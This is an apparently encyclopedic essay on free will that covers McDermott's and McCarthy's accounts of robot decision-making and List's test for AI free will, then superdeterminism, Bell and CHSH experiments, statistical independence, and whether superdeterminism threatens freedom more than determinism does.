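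Fictionalists and compatibilists still disagree about what people deserve. A compatibilist judge can say that a thief deserves prison, but a fictionalist judge can say only that he deserves it within the fiction of free will. Since the thief would really go to prison, she needs a reason that doesn't depend on the fiction, such as protecting the public. Once she has that reason, she no longer needs the fiction. Criminal law, which Vaihinger thought rests on the fiction of freedom, is therefore one of the fiction's least convincing uses.

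### The robot beside the bomb

In May 1988, Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, proposed on an artificial intelligence mailing list that a machine would need something like Kant's idea of freedom for purely practical reasons. A reply in AIList Digest (1988) quotes his claim that any system able to model situations it takes part in must mark its symbol for itself as "a singularity with respect to causality".

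In *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, a chapter of his book *Mind and Mechanism* (2001), McDermott imagines a robot that predicts events by running a causal model of its surroundings. The model represents the robot with a symbol, R, and places R next to a bomb with a lit fuse. The robot has no plans to move, so the model predicts that the bomb will destroy it. But the robot has a standing order to avoid damage, so this prediction makes it drop its current plan and find a better one. It rolls away, so the prediction turns out false.

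R does no better if it predicts that it will survive. In a longer post to AIList Digest on 30 May 1988, McDermott has R watch a second robot, C, wander up to the bomb. R knows that C understands bombs and has plenty of time to escape, so it sensibly infers that C will be fine and does nothing. Now suppose R notices that it is itself next to the bomb and reasons in the same way: R understands bombs and has plenty of time, "so I need do nothing". If it acts on this conclusion, it will still be there when the bomb explodes. The inference works for C because it relies on C deciding to escape, but when R applies it to itself, it keeps R from making that decision.

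McDermott adds that something like this is common in people, and that philosophers call it weakness of will. A smoker who thinks "I'm going to give up soon, so this one won't matter" is forecasting a decision instead of making it.

R can safely conclude that the bomb will destroy it if it stays and won't if it rolls away, which is enough to make it roll away. So while R is deciding, its model has to leave R's next action open, although it can treat everything else, including C, as caused. McDermott calls this exempting R from causality. The exemption would be pointless if R were bound and gagged and floating down a river, because its decisions would make no difference. The exemption also ends once R has decided, and R can then study the causes of its own choice just as it would study C's. R should also distinguish other deciders from things like thunderstorms, because giving a decider a good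 reason is one of the best ways to make it do something.

In the book McDermott also argues that a model that included its own predicting would have to contain a complete model of itself, "which is incoherent". If R tried to predict itself by running a simulation on a faster processor, the simulated R would look for a faster processor too. Akman (2003), in *Reading McDermott*, retells the story with a charging bull and takes the purpose of the exemption to be avoiding this infinite regress. But "incoherent" seems too strong, since a program can contain a full copy of its own code. The trouble starts when it tries to run the copy to the end before acting, and there are formal results about that. McDermott was more careful in 1988, when he said that a robot can simulate its past and future decisions in as much detail as it likes, but that simulating its present decision is pointless because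 it would find itself simulating the start of a simulation.

### Is this freedom only ignorance?

David Sher, who took part in the same discussion, suggested that we seem free to ourselves because our imperfect self-models sometimes mispredict our reactions. McDermott rejected this, pointing out that we make wrong predictions about other systems too. "Free will is not due to ignorance," he wrote. He imagined a robot with such a routine life that, before a decision, it often knows its entire program and everything its sensors will report. It can simulate the decision in advance, perhaps to save time later. When the moment comes, it still has to choose, taking the result of the simulation into account. It may well choose the same thing, but McDermott still counts this as a real decision.

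Blum and Blum (2022) put more weight on what the agent doesn't yet know. Their robot lives in a deterministic world, such as John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Their account relies on the time the robot takes to work out a choice. Learning the answer early would then seem to end the robot's freedom, whereas McDermott thinks it would not.

McDermott is right that ignorance isn't enough for free will, since a man falling off a cliff doesn't become free by not knowing where he will land. But his well-informed robot may not show that an agent can be free without ignorance. If the simulation compared the options and the robot later just follows the result, it seems to have made its decision during the simulation, before it knew what it would decide.

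McDermott thinks very simple systems can have a little free will. His example is a program that schedules the movement of goods in and out of a warehouse. It treats other agents' shipments as fixed and chooses when to schedule its own. He calls this "rudimentary" free will. He thinks the program would have full free will if it also noticed the difference between boxes that others move and boxes whose movements depend on its own decisions. He accepts that such a system might be neither conscious nor moral.

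By 2001 McDermott had defined a system as having free will if and only if it makes decisions using causal models in which the symbols for itself are marked as exempt from causality. By this standard people have free will, and probably so do many mammals. To the objection that he has reduced free will to a belief in free will, which would be like calling anyone who thinks he is God divine, McDermott answers that the definition isn't circular because the belief is about exemption from causal laws. He is right, but believing that one is exempt doesn't make one exempt, as he more or less admits. He grants that the account may seem "disappointingly trivial", but thinks any other kind of free will is unlikely to exist, so we should explain why people feel free instead of asking how the feeling could be true. Like Kant, he thinks we can't act on the opposite view, since anyone who says "Because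 we can't make decisions, we should…" is already assuming that we can.

The definition also needs McDermott's 1988 condition that the outcome of comparing the options must govern what the system does. Luke, the agoraphobic, may regard his next step as open and weigh the reasons for going out, but he stays home whatever he concludes. In the book, McDermott says that an alcoholic loses his freedom by ceasing to believe in it. This may be true of some alcoholics, but others believe every morning that the decision is theirs and drink anyway.

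### McCarthy's "I can, but I won't"

In his 1984 letter *Free will and determinism*, John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, asked what attitude we should build into a robot about its own free will. He thought the robot clearly has to apply the word "can" to itself, because to choose well it must reason about what it can and cannot do. He recalled that his younger daughter answered "I can, but I won't" when asked whether she could do something.

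McCarthy (2000) shows how that reply can be true in a deterministic system. In a simple example, three machines send each other signals. Machine 2 stores a number that starts at 0 and never goes down, and signals from machines 1 and 3 add to it. At the first step, machine 1's rules make it send a 2, so the number jumps to 2 and will never be 1. To find out what machine 1 *can* do, McCarthy disconnects its output and considers every signal that we could feed in instead. Feeding in a 1 makes the number 1, so machine 1 can make the number 1, although it won't. If we replace machine 3's output instead, machine 3 can't make the number 1 whatever signal we feed in, because machine 1 has already pushed the number past 1.

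What a person can do depends on which of his movements or internal signals we imagine replacing. If we replace the movements of his joints, he can jump over a building, since some sequence of movements would get him over it. If we replace the nerve signals to his muscles, he can't, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned. If we replace the decisions that an imagined "organ of will" sends to the rest of his brain, he can't dial the President's private number, because he doesn't know it. If we keep going back, we reach a sense of "can" in which he can do only what he actually does, and McCarthy considers that sense superfluous.

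McCarthy thinks we use several of these senses and shouldn't look for a best one, which fits Kratzer's point that "can" always means "can, in view of" something. But McCarthy's method doesn't settle whether Luke can go out. Suitable nerve signals would take him outside, so he counts as able to go out unless we make the cut before his phobia has its effect, and the method doesn't tell us when to do that.

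McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, adds an account of how such an agent chooses. It has two parts. One works out the possible actions and their consequences, writing Result(*a*, *s*) for the situation that would follow if the agent did *a* in situation *s*. This is a non-deterministic theory, because it covers every available action without implying which one will happen. The other part compares the results:

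Choose(*a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if the agent prefers Result(*a*₁, *s*) to Result(*a*₂, *s*), and *a*₂ otherwise.

If we add that the agent does whatever it chooses, the theory becomes deterministic. McCarthy's example is greedy John, who always prefers to be richer. One action would leave him with two million dollars and the other with one million, so he will take the first. But he could only work this out by considering the second action, even though he was never going to take it.

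Having free will in this sense depends on how a system works inside. A noughts-and-crosses program has it if it compares possible moves, but not if it plays the same moves by looking up each position in a table. A blink reflex protects an animal's eyes without free will, but weighing up whether to push through thorny bushes would count.

McCarthy doubted that animals other than humans do much of this, and proposed an experiment to test whether apes can. The ape moves a lever to knock a prize off a shelf to the left or the right, and six baffles then deflect the prize either to the ape or to a rival. There are 64 ways to set the baffles. If the ape trains on 32 of them and then succeeds on the other 32 without further trial and error, we can reasonably conclude that it can predict where the prize will go.

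### List's test for artificial agents

McCarthy thinks chess programs have free will, but List disagrees. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List applies his three conditions for free will to artificial systems: intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. For each condition, he asks whether we *need* to describe the system that way to explain what it does. A system has causal control, for example, if its goals and representations make the difference to its actions, meaning that it wouldn't have acted without them and would have acted the same way with them in similar circumstances.

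List thinks it would be an over-interpretation to say that a chess computer has free will. We can describe the computer as choosing, since it considers the legal moves and picks the one with the highest score. But he points out that we can also describe it as a device that goes from each position to exactly one next position, which mentions no choices and seems to explain its play equally well. He takes the same view of a thermostat. If an artificial system were so complex that we could explain it only in terms of goals and options, he would say that it has free will, as he thinks companies do. Its deterministic code wouldn't rule this out, because of his argument about levels of description. It still wouldn't be morally responsible unless it was also capable of moral thinking.

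List's verdict on the thermostat is easy to accept, but the chess computer is less clear. It gets from one position to the next by following the rule "play the move with the highest score". List notes that if we need the computer's goals to state this rule, one might argue that we haven't really eliminated choice. His test also seems to depend on who is doing the explaining. McCarthy (2000) imagines superhuman Martians who can predict a chess program by following its electronics, and such Martians might not need to describe people as agents either. List can answer that they would be missing real patterns in human behaviour, but a chess program's play has real patterns too. McCarthy's test avoids the problem because it depends on how the system works, but by that test a program playing noughts and crosses has free will.

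### A falsehood or an independent variable?

McDermott's book suggests that when his robot exempts itself from causality, its model contains a falsehood. The robot's actions are "entirely caused by events", and the model has to represent them differently. He also claims that any system that chooses by modelling its own behaviour, and has beliefs about its decisions, will believe that they are undetermined. If determinism is true, this belief is a fiction much like Vaihinger's, except that the robot need not know it is false.

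McDermott had given a different answer in 1988. Andrew Gelsey had pointed out that a robot playing billiards could solve an equation to find the force it needs, without simulating any alternative shots. McDermott replied that the robot would then be treating the force as an independent variable, and that a robot is free if it notices that it is doing this. But someone who solves an equation for *x* isn't claiming that *x* has no causes.

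Scientists use causal models in the same way. In *Causal Fictionalism*, Eagle (2023) distinguishes variables whose values a model determines from exogenous ones, whose values come from outside it. In his example of mosquito nets and malaria, researchers can treat the number of nets as something they set, and work out how many children will fall ill. They know that factories and budgets affect the number of nets, and leaving these causes out of the model doesn't deny them. Eagle quotes the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who thought the difference between cause and effect came from deliberation, in which we are "tracing the different consequences of our possible actions". McCarthy does the same thing when he replaces a machine's output with signals from outside.

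An incompatibilist can object that the diner's model includes something impossible, rather than just leaving something out. To compare her options, she considers what would happen if she ordered spaghetti now, given everything that has happened so far. Under determinism, no lawful history contains both that exact past and that order. For McCarthy, though, an agent compares "approximate situations" rather than full states of the world. These might include the menu and the prices but not the position of every particle. As in List's table of histories, a description that leaves out so much can fit either order. This makes her model consistent with the laws, though it doesn't show that she could have ordered spaghetti in the all-in sense.

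Eagle's own view complicates the comparison with science. He argues that fundamental physics has no obvious place for a relation in which one local event makes another happen, and he explores treating causal talk as a fiction we can't do without. If that is right, the claim that nets prevent malaria is a fiction, and so is the diner's model of her lunch, in which her choice is no more fictional than the rest.

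The independent-variable answer seems right about what deciding requires. The warehouse scheduler can select its shipments without any belief about whether its selections have causes, so McDermott's argument doesn't show that a decider must believe something false. But the other answer may be right about many people, because someone can easily go from ignoring the causes of a choice to thinking it has none. Someone who notices this mistake can correct it and keep making decisions as before. McDermott reports that accepting his own theory didn't change how he thinks about his actions.

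Neither answer supports blame, because the exemption applies only to a choice the agent is still making. Once a thief has stolen a coat, he can look back and conclude that he was, in McDermott's words, "led inexorably to a wrong decision". The judge never had the thief's reason to treat the theft as uncaused, because it wasn't her decision.

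## What superdeterminism says

Someone who studies mosquito nets and malaria assumes she can set the number of nets independently of whatever else makes people ill. Physicists make a similar assumption, called statistical independence, about the settings of their measuring devices. Superdeterminists drop this assumption to explain some puzzling quantum experiments without faster-than-light influences. Most physicists think this benefit doesn't justify giving up the assumption.

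### A Bell experiment

A source sends out pairs of particles, one particle from each pair to Alice's laboratory and the other to Bob's. Each laboratory has a device with two settings, 0 and 1. For every pair, Alice and Bob each pick a setting at the last moment, and each device then shows +1 or −1. The laboratories are so far apart that even a signal travelling at the speed of light could not carry Alice's setting to Bob's device before it shows its result.

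After many thousands of pairs, Alice and Bob compare notes. For each combination of settings they multiply their two results and take the average, which is 1 if the results always matched and −1 if they never did. Let E₀₁ be the average when Alice used setting 0 and Bob used setting 1, and so on. They then work out

S = E₀₀ + E₀₁ + E₁₀ − E₁₁.

The physicist John Bell proved the first theorem about such experiments in 1964. The version that uses S is called CHSH, after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, who published it in 1969.

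Suppose each particle leaves the source with hidden properties that fix what its device will show at either setting. Let A₀ and A₁ be the results Alice would get at her two settings, and B₀ and B₁ the results Bob would get at his. Locality means that Bob's setting can't affect Alice's result, so A₀ is the same number whatever Bob does. For any single pair,

A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁ = A₀(B₀ + B₁) + A₁(B₀ − B₁).

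If B₀ and B₁ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, it is the other way round. So the expression is always 2 or −2, and its average over any collection of pairs is at most 2.

But Alice and Bob never measure that whole expression. They can use only one combination of settings on each pair, so the four averages in S come from four different batches of pairs. To conclude that S is at most 2, we have to assume that all four batches contain the same mixture of hidden properties, apart from sampling error. This is statistical independence. If λ stands for the hidden properties of a pair, and *x* and *y* for the two settings, it says that

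p(λ | *x*, *y*) = p(λ).

Waegell (2026), in *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality*, illustrates the idea with a pack of cards. If we deal a shuffled pack into two face-down piles, we expect each to be about half red. If we turned the cards over and found all the red ones in one pile, we would stop trusting the shuffle. In a superdeterministic theory, properties that nobody can see are sorted unevenly in a similar way, however good the shuffle is.

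Quantum mechanics predicts that S can reach 2√2, or about 2.83, and experimenters have repeatedly measured values above 2. At least one assumption in the derivation must therefore be false. In standard quantum mechanics, statistical independence holds, and hidden properties do not account for the matching results. Bohmian mechanics, in which a wave guides particles that always have definite positions, violates locality. Superdeterminists keep both locality and hidden properties but reject statistical independence.

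### Four lists that break the bound

S is largest when the results match at every combination of settings except 1 and 1, where they must differ. Each list in the table meets this condition at only three of the four combinations. The lists are adapted from a model in *Measurement-dependence cost for Bell nonlocality* (Hall and Branciard, 2020).

| List | A₀ | A₁ | B₀ | B₁ | Fails when Alice and Bob choose |
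|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + | 1 and 1 |
| 2 | + | − | + | + | 1 and 0 |
| 3 | + | + | + | − | 0 and 1 |
| 4 | + | − | − | + | 0 and 0 |

If all four lists are equally common whatever the settings, a quarter of the pairs in each batch fail, and S is exactly 2. S can be higher if the mixture depends on the settings. If no pair is measured at the combination where its list fails, S is 4. If 14.6 per cent of the pairs in each batch fail, S is 2.83, as in quantum mechanics. Flipping every sign in the list for a random half of the pairs makes each laboratory's results look like fair coin tosses, without changing S.

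Nothing travels between the laboratories in this model. Alice and Bob couldn't discover the dependence between the settings and the lists from their notes, because the notes record the settings and results but not the lists. *The Bell Experiment, Monadically* (2026) argues more generally that no test on the record of a run can detect this kind of dependence.

The model's flexibility is also a weakness. *The significance of measurement independence for Bell inequalities and locality* (Hall, 2015) shows that without statistical independence, any pattern of results has a local deterministic model, including patterns that would appear to let Alice send Bob messages faster than light. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has asked why S goes no higher than 2.83 if the universe could arrange any of these patterns. A superdeterministic theory has to explain this limit, since giving up statistical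 independence allows a value of 2.83 but doesn't predict it.

### How little dependence is enough

In 1988 Carl Brans published the first explicit local, deterministic model of such results. Hall calculates that its hidden properties carry up to one bit of information about the settings, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. *Relaxed Bell inequalities and Kochen-Specker theorems* (Hall, 2011) reduces this to about 0.066 bits for a standard type of entangled pair measured in any directions. A model that keeps statistical independence and instead sends signals between the laboratories needs a whole bit.

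The figure is correct, but Hall later qualified it. Hall and Branciard found that, in general, the model works only if the settings influence the particles at an earlier time. The four lists show why. List 1 can't occur when Alice and Bob both choose setting 1, but it can occur when only one of them does. An influence from the source can bias each person's choice, but it can't coordinate the two. At best, it can reduce how often each of them chooses setting 1 from half the time to about 38 per cent.

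Hall and Branciard calculate that reaching 2.83 in the CHSH experiment requires 0.046 bits if the settings can influence the past, and 0.080 bits if all influences run forwards in time. It requires 2 bits if the hidden properties fix both settings completely, which Hall and Branciard call "superdeterministic".

Even 0.080 bits isn't negligible. If patients' hidden state of health shifted their chances of getting a drug from 50–50 to 62–38, the trial could be badly misleading.

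### Settings from quasars

One way to protect statistical independence is to base the settings on something that is very unlikely to have been in contact with the particles. Physicists have chosen each setting using the colour of light from quasars, the extremely bright centres of distant galaxies, and S was still above 2. The light had been travelling for billions of years, so unless something changed its colour on the way, any ordinary influence that linked the settings to the particles must have acted before the light left the quasars.

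This excludes every mechanism that operates in or near the laboratory, such as a faulty random number generator, but not a correlation that goes back to the beginning of the universe or follows from a law of nature. Hossenfelder and Palmer (2019), in *Rethinking Superdeterminism*, add that in a superdeterministic theory, light of a slightly different colour might have required other changes too, so that the experimenter decided not to use the quasar at all. They also point out that a high value of S shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one.

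They are right, and the same reply works for any source of settings, including human choices, so no choice of settings could ever count against superdeterminism in general. The quasar tests still make it harder to believe, because whatever correlates the particles with an electronic random number generator must also correlate them with ancient quasar light.

### What superdeterminism is not

A deterministic world can satisfy statistical independence. Bohmian mechanics, for example, is deterministic and is usually understood to satisfy it. Bell imagined a generator that picks a setting according to whether the millionth digit of some input is odd or even. That digit may be fully determined, but it is hard to see why it should have anything to do with a particle across the room. Determinism requires only that the past fix both the digit and the particle's state, while superdeterminism also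 requires the two to be correlated.

Roger Penrose used the term "strong determinism" for the idea that the laws allow only one history of the world. Ordinary deterministic laws allow many, one for each possible starting state. The single history of a strongly deterministic world might contain well-mixed samples or badly mixed ones, so strong determinism doesn't imply superdeterminism. Superdeterminism doesn't imply strong determinism either, because its laws could allow many histories as long as the samples are badly mixed in all of them.

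In retrocausal theories, a measurement affects the particles at an earlier time. In a model by Olivier Costa de Beauregard, Alice's result travels back to the source, which then prepares the other particle to match and sends it to Bob. The second particle therefore sets out with properties that depend on Alice's setting. In *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories*, Waegell and McQueen (2025) deny that this violates statistical independence, though it appears to. They think we should follow the order of causes instead of the order of times. In the causal order, Alice chooses before the second particle has any properties, and the first particle's properties are independent of her choice. Hossenfelder and Palmer say that no superdeterministic model they know of sends information backwards in time.

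Authors also disagree about which theories count as superdeterministic. Waegell and McQueen include every theory in which good random sampling systematically fails to produce representative samples, even indeterministic ones. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) uses the word only for local, deterministic hidden-variable theories that violate statistical independence. Hossenfelder and Palmer also require determinism.

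### Special beginnings, luck and laws

Waegell and McQueen classify superdeterministic theories by the reason the samples are unrepresentative. One possible reason is that a deterministic universe started in a very special state. In a model that Gerardo Ciepielewski, Elias Okon and Daniel Sudarsky published in 2023, every point of space contains its own simulation of an entire universe, and what happens at a point depends only on the simulation there. All the simulations start identical. Every particle therefore carries information about every setting that anyone will ever choose, although nothing passes between points. Its inventors don't regard the model as a serious competitor to the standard interpretations of quantum mechanics.

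Luck could also explain the measured correlations. Suppose entangled pairs obey the quantum correlations only half the time, but all the pairs that physicists have measured happened to obey them, much as a fair coin could land heads a million times in a row. Waegell and McQueen see no strong reason to think this is less plausible than a specially chosen initial state of the universe. They may be right, but both explanations seem implausible.

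Finally, the laws of nature might exclude certain combinations of hidden properties and settings. Waegell and McQueen imagine goblins who read each particle's hidden properties and tamper with brains and random number generators so that the excluded combinations never occur. The goblins stand in for whatever the real mechanism is. The four lists would be a theory of this kind if a law prevented each list from occurring with the settings at which it fails. Sandro Donadi and Sabine Hossenfelder proposed another example in 2020, a toy model in which the state of the particles at the source depends on the settings they will meet later. That state gives no results for any other settings.

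### The dispute over Palmer's theory

Tim Palmer's invariant set theory is harder to classify. In this theory, the state of the universe always stays on a fractal, an infinitely detailed shape full of gaps, within the space of all conceivable states. States in the gaps are physically impossible. The state in which Bob used his other setting may lie in a gap, in which case the question of what would have happened has no answer.

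Palmer (2026), in *Impossible Counterfactuals, Discrete Hilbert Space and Bell's Theorem*, develops this into what he calls rational quantum mechanics. In this theory, a quantum state exists relative to a given measurement only if certain numbers are fractions. For example, the cosine of the angle between Alice's and Bob's exact measuring directions must be a fraction, and other angles must be fractions of a full circle. Such an angle has a fractional cosine only in a few special cases, by a result in number theory called Niven's theorem. Palmer concludes that if the measurements Alice and Bob actually make have results, then at least one of the other measurements that Bell's proof considers almost certainly has no result. The proof requires all of these measurements to have results, so it doesn't apply.

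Palmer agrees that statistical independence fails in his theory, but only for *exact* settings. Nobody controls those, since a passing gravitational wave is enough to alter them. Statistical independence holds for settings as experimenters choose them, to finite accuracy. He is willing to call the theory superdeterministic if the word covers every violation of statistical independence, but not if it implies an implausible correlation between settings and particles.

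Waegell and McQueen accept that a 2022 version of the theory, by Hance, Hossenfelder and Palmer, is local and superdeterministic. In that version, the fractal already exists when Alice and Bob choose their settings, and it rules out some choices. But in 2024 Palmer held that they can choose any settings they like and that their choices help to select the fractal, all at once across space and time. Waegell and McQueen object that this selection must combine information from distant laboratories, which makes the theory nonlocal. They also think that what gets selected is a measurement result. Everyone expects results to depend on settings, so this would not violate statistical independence, and the theory would not be superdeterministic either. In a 2026 paper, Palmer maintains that the theory is local, because if Bob alone had chosen differently, Alice's result would have been the same.

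The distinction between chosen and exact settings doesn't seem to remove the difficulty. We can count the uncontrolled details of each device as further hidden variables. If the details at each end depended only on the particles and on what happens at that end, the usual derivation would hold and S could not exceed 2. So the details in Alice's laboratory have to fit those in Bob's, as Palmer's rule about the angle between the exact settings requires. Palmer would answer that a geometrical law makes them fit, so this shouldn't be called a conspiracy.

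### Is it a conspiracy, and would it ruin science?

The best-known objection to superdeterminism is that scientists could use it to explain away any experiment. In a comment that Hossenfelder and Palmer quote, Tim Maudlin compares superdeterminists to defenders of the tobacco industry. Suppose researchers toss coins to decide which mice will breathe smoke, and those mice get cancer. A tobacco company could say that the coin tosses somehow selected the mice that were going to get cancer anyway. Maudlin calls this "completely and totally unscientific".

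Augustin Baas and Baptiste Le Bihan argue that a theory in which statistical independence failed everywhere would undermine itself, because we could no longer trust any experiments, including those that gave us reason to believe the theory. Most superdeterminists therefore confine the failure to experiments on entangled particles. But we could use the same coin to choose a setting in a Bell experiment and to assign a patient to a drug. Waegell and McQueen see no contradiction in supposing that the coin is correlated with the particles and not with the patient's health, but they say superdeterminists need to explain why it would be. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen concluded that decoherence, the process that hides quantum effects in large objects, couldn't explain it.

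Valeria Allori objects that superdeterminism needs an extremely unusual universe. She relies on a proof that, for typical initial conditions of the universe, balls hitting rows of pegs on a board bounce left about as often as right. She takes this to show that statistical independence typically holds as well. Waegell and McQueen answer that the proof assumes determinism and the absence of anything like goblins. If they are right, Allori's objection applies to theories with a special beginning but not to those whose laws exclude certain combinations.

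Hossenfelder and Palmer reply to the conspiracy charge that a theory explains something if it lets us calculate results more simply than by listing them. A superdeterministic theory that had to write every result into the initial state would fail this test, but we can't conclude that a theory fails just because it violates statistical independence. They also answer Bell's example of the millionth digit. It seems contrived for a law to allow our world but forbid one in which only that digit differed, because we assume the two would be very similar. But the two worlds could be far apart under the *p*-adic metric, a different mathematical measure of distance that suits fractals. A superdeterministic theory therefore need not be contrived, though this doesn't show that any existing theory gives us a good reason to measure distance in that way.

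Their reply about smoking is less convincing. They say that particles measured in January and particles measured at different settings in February need not differ in their hidden properties, but that we can't infer that the February particles would have behaved the same way at the January settings. This may be true of Palmer's theory, in which such questions can lack answers. But in the model with the four lists, the batches contain different mixtures, just as Maudlin's two groups of mice would.

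Giacomo Andreoletti and Louis Vervoort think superdeterminism is suspected of conspiracy because it seems to imply something strange, that if the experimenters had turned their devices to other angles, different photons would have arrived. They think the "if" clause should also include the assumption that nature is local, since Bell's theorem then leads us to expect different photons. Waegell and McQueen call this reply "not unreasonable" but think it misses the real complaint. For them, a theory is conspiratorial if it implies that nature systematically deceives experimenters, as superdeterminism does. All our experience suggests that we could have measured the same photons at the other angles, but according to superdeterminism we never can.

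### Models and predictions in 2026

Waegell and McQueen conclude that superdeterminism is "pre-scientific", rather than scientific or unscientific. They use the philosopher Imre Lakatos's standard, by which a good research programme keeps predicting new facts and experiments confirm some of them. Superdeterminism doesn't meet that standard yet, but they think it is too early to give up on it.

There are several other models. Gerard 't Hooft has proposed that the world is a cellular automaton, like the Game of Life. Hossenfelder and Palmer, who are sympathetic, say the challenge is to get predictions out of it. *How Gravity Can Explain the Collapse of the Wavefunction* (2025) describes a superdeterministic theory in which gravity makes quantum states settle into definite results. The theory recovers the usual quantum probabilities by assuming a suitable distribution of hidden variables. The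 paper concedes that this assumption may look ad hoc, though no more so than the corresponding rule in standard quantum mechanics.

Hossenfelder and Palmer also propose a test that doesn't depend on a particular model. If hidden variables fix the results, nearly identical experiments should give similar results. They therefore suggest repeating a measurement in quick succession with a very small, very cold detector, and looking for patterns where quantum mechanics predicts none. But nobody can say how similar the repetitions must be without a detailed theory, so if no pattern appeared, a superdeterminist could always say that the detector was too warm. Waegell and McQueen don't find the tests proposed so far compelling.

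Palmer (2025), in *Rational Quantum Mechanics*, makes a much sharper prediction about quantum computers. In standard quantum mechanics, describing *N* entangled qubits, the units of a quantum computer, can take 2^(*N*+1) − 2 independent numbers. In Palmer's theory each qubit carries only a finite number of bits, *L*, so *N* qubits carry *N* × *L*. If *L* were 16, five qubits would have 80 bits for 62 numbers, but six would have 96 bits for 126 numbers, too few for even one bit each. Palmer thinks that *L* is actually enormous and is set by gravity. He estimates that there are too few bits beyond about 200 to 400 qubits with current technologies, and beyond 1,000 at most with any technology. Past that point, algorithms that use the full range of quantum states should gain no further advantage over ordinary computers. No quantum computer should therefore ever factor the 2,048-bit numbers used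 in encryption, unless an ordinary computer can do it too.

Nobody has yet tested this prediction, though Palmer thinks a test may be possible within five years. If a quantum computer factors such a number with a method that depends on full entanglement, that would be strong evidence against his theory. If quantum computers stall where he predicts, and engineering problems can't explain it, that would be evidence against standard quantum mechanics. It would also support his claim that quantum states are discrete, but other superdeterministic theories needn't share that claim. No experiment has so far confirmed a distinctive prediction of any superdeterministic theory.

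## Whether superdeterminism threatens freedom more than determinism does

John Bell said in a 1985 BBC interview that superdeterminism involves "the complete absence of free will" (quoted in Baas and Le Bihan, 2020, *What does the world look like according to superdeterminism?*). In 1990 he wrote that in a superdeterministic theory experimenters' apparent free will would be illusory, and so would any other apparent randomness. Most people who write about superdeterminism now think Bell was wrong, on the grounds that ordinary determinism already raises whatever problem there is for free will. Waegell and McQueen think he may have been right, at least on some compatibilist accounts of the ability to do otherwise.

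### Free variables and free will

Bell's theorem treats the settings as "free variables", whose values come from outside the theory, like the number of mosquito nets in Eagle's example. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (Abellán, Acín and colleagues, 2018) reprints passages in which Bell explains the idea. He thought that quantum theory, as physicists use it, has such variables, which give "free willed experimenters" something to act on. He admitted that it isn't clear where the outside begins. A physicist can treat a magnet's field as external, or include the magnet in the theory and treat only its control knob as external. She can even include the knob and treat only something in her own brain as external. The setting is then no longer a free variable, and how closely it matches one depends on how accurately she carries out her intention.

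Bell's theorem assumes that the measurement settings are statistically independent of the hidden variables, which is different from assuming free will. Bell expected any serious theory to allow a computer, which has no free will, to generate settings "sufficiently free for the purpose at hand". Conversely, Abellán and colleagues point out that a completely free choice could fail to be independent of the hidden variables if it influenced them.

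### A hundred thousand people choose the settings

Bell had considered letting people choose the settings, but this was impractical in the 1970s. The BIG Bell Test, whose main run was on 30 November 2016, used about 100,000 volunteers. They played an online game in which they typed 0s and 1s as unpredictably as they could while a program tried to guess the next digit. Twelve laboratories on five continents used their 97 million digits to choose the settings for 13 experiments.

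The players' choices weren't very random. They typed 0 about 52 per cent of the time and switched from one digit to the other about 64 per cent of the time, whereas a fair coin would switch half the time. But settings can have patterns and still be independent of the particles, so this didn't spoil the test. People also take longer to choose than the 43 milliseconds light would need to cross the Earth, so a signal could in principle have carried each choice to the distant particle before anyone measured it. The organisers tried to make such an influence less plausible by sending the same digits to many different kinds of experiment at once.

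Most of the experiments found strong violations of the limits that local hidden-variable theories must obey. In Vienna, S was 2.639 when people chose the settings and 2.643 when a machine did, a difference within the margin of error. *Experimental test of measurement dependent local Bell inequality with human free will* (2018) uses one of the experiments to estimate how far hidden variables would have to constrain people's choices to explain the results. Roughly speaking, some hidden states would have to reduce the chance of at least one combination of settings from one in four to one in ten.

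Abellán and colleagues conclude that if human will is free, and nothing travels faster than light, some physical events are intrinsically random. Here "free" has to mean independent of everything that happened before, and superdeterminists deny that anyone's choices are free in that sense. Hossenfelder and Palmer object that one can't prove freedom of choice by assuming it. Baas and Le Bihan add that if we assume people are free in this sense, involving more of them only produces digits faster. Abellán and colleagues accept that no experiment can test superdeterminism.

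Compatibilists can't use the experiment to defend free will either. In their view, a player is free if she types what she wants for her own reasons, and her typing could still be correlated with the photons in Vienna.

### The argument that nothing is added

According to Weinstein (2012), in *Patterns in the Fabric of Nature*, Gerard 't Hooft replied that Bell's worry relies on an idea of free will that ordinary determinism already rules out. Baas and Le Bihan argue that superdeterminism is just determinism plus an unusual beginning of the universe. If free will is compatible with determinism, they say, it isn't clear why it should be incompatible with superdeterminism. They also rely on the philosopher Michael Esfeld, who argued that Bell's theorem doesn't depend on whether the world is deterministic. Hossenfelder (2020), in *Superdeterminism*, likewise says that the "super" in the name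 has nothing to do with free will.

Hossenfelder and Palmer distinguish two definitions of free will. One is the ability to have done otherwise, which makes sense only if our theory of physics allows a world in which we did otherwise. Superdeterministic theories may exclude some of these worlds. The other is the absence of constraints that stop us from doing what we want, and an experimenter can have this whatever properties the photons have. They compare statistical dependence with Pauli's exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons from being in exactly the same state but which nobody considers a threat to a physicist's free will.

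But even if free will is compatible with determinism, it may not be compatible with superdeterminism. Compatibilists think that determinism doesn't by itself rule out free will, but they don't think that people are free in every deterministic world, because hypnotists or brain implants could control people in some of them. So we need to ask what superdeterminism adds to determinism. Esfeld's point doesn't answer this, because it concerns what Bell's theorem assumes, not what experimenters could do if statistical independence failed.

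Weinstein considered the question in an earlier paper, *Nonlocality without nonlocality* (2008). He thought the correlations would threaten free will only if they prevented people from acting on their thoughts and inclinations, which he believed would require physics that conflicts with relativity.

### The photons that only one set-up can measure

Waegell and McQueen give an example with two polarisers, filters that either absorb a photon or let it through. In set-up A, an experimenter sets the left one at 0 degrees and the right one at 30 degrees, and measures a group of photons, ensemble *a*. In set-up B, she would have turned each polariser a further 30 degrees. She naturally believes that she could have used set-up B on the same photons. But if superdeterminism is true and the laws of nature exclude that combination, she is wrong, and a different ensemble, *b*, would have arrived had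 she chosen B.

Whether this limits her free will depends on which account of free will one accepts.

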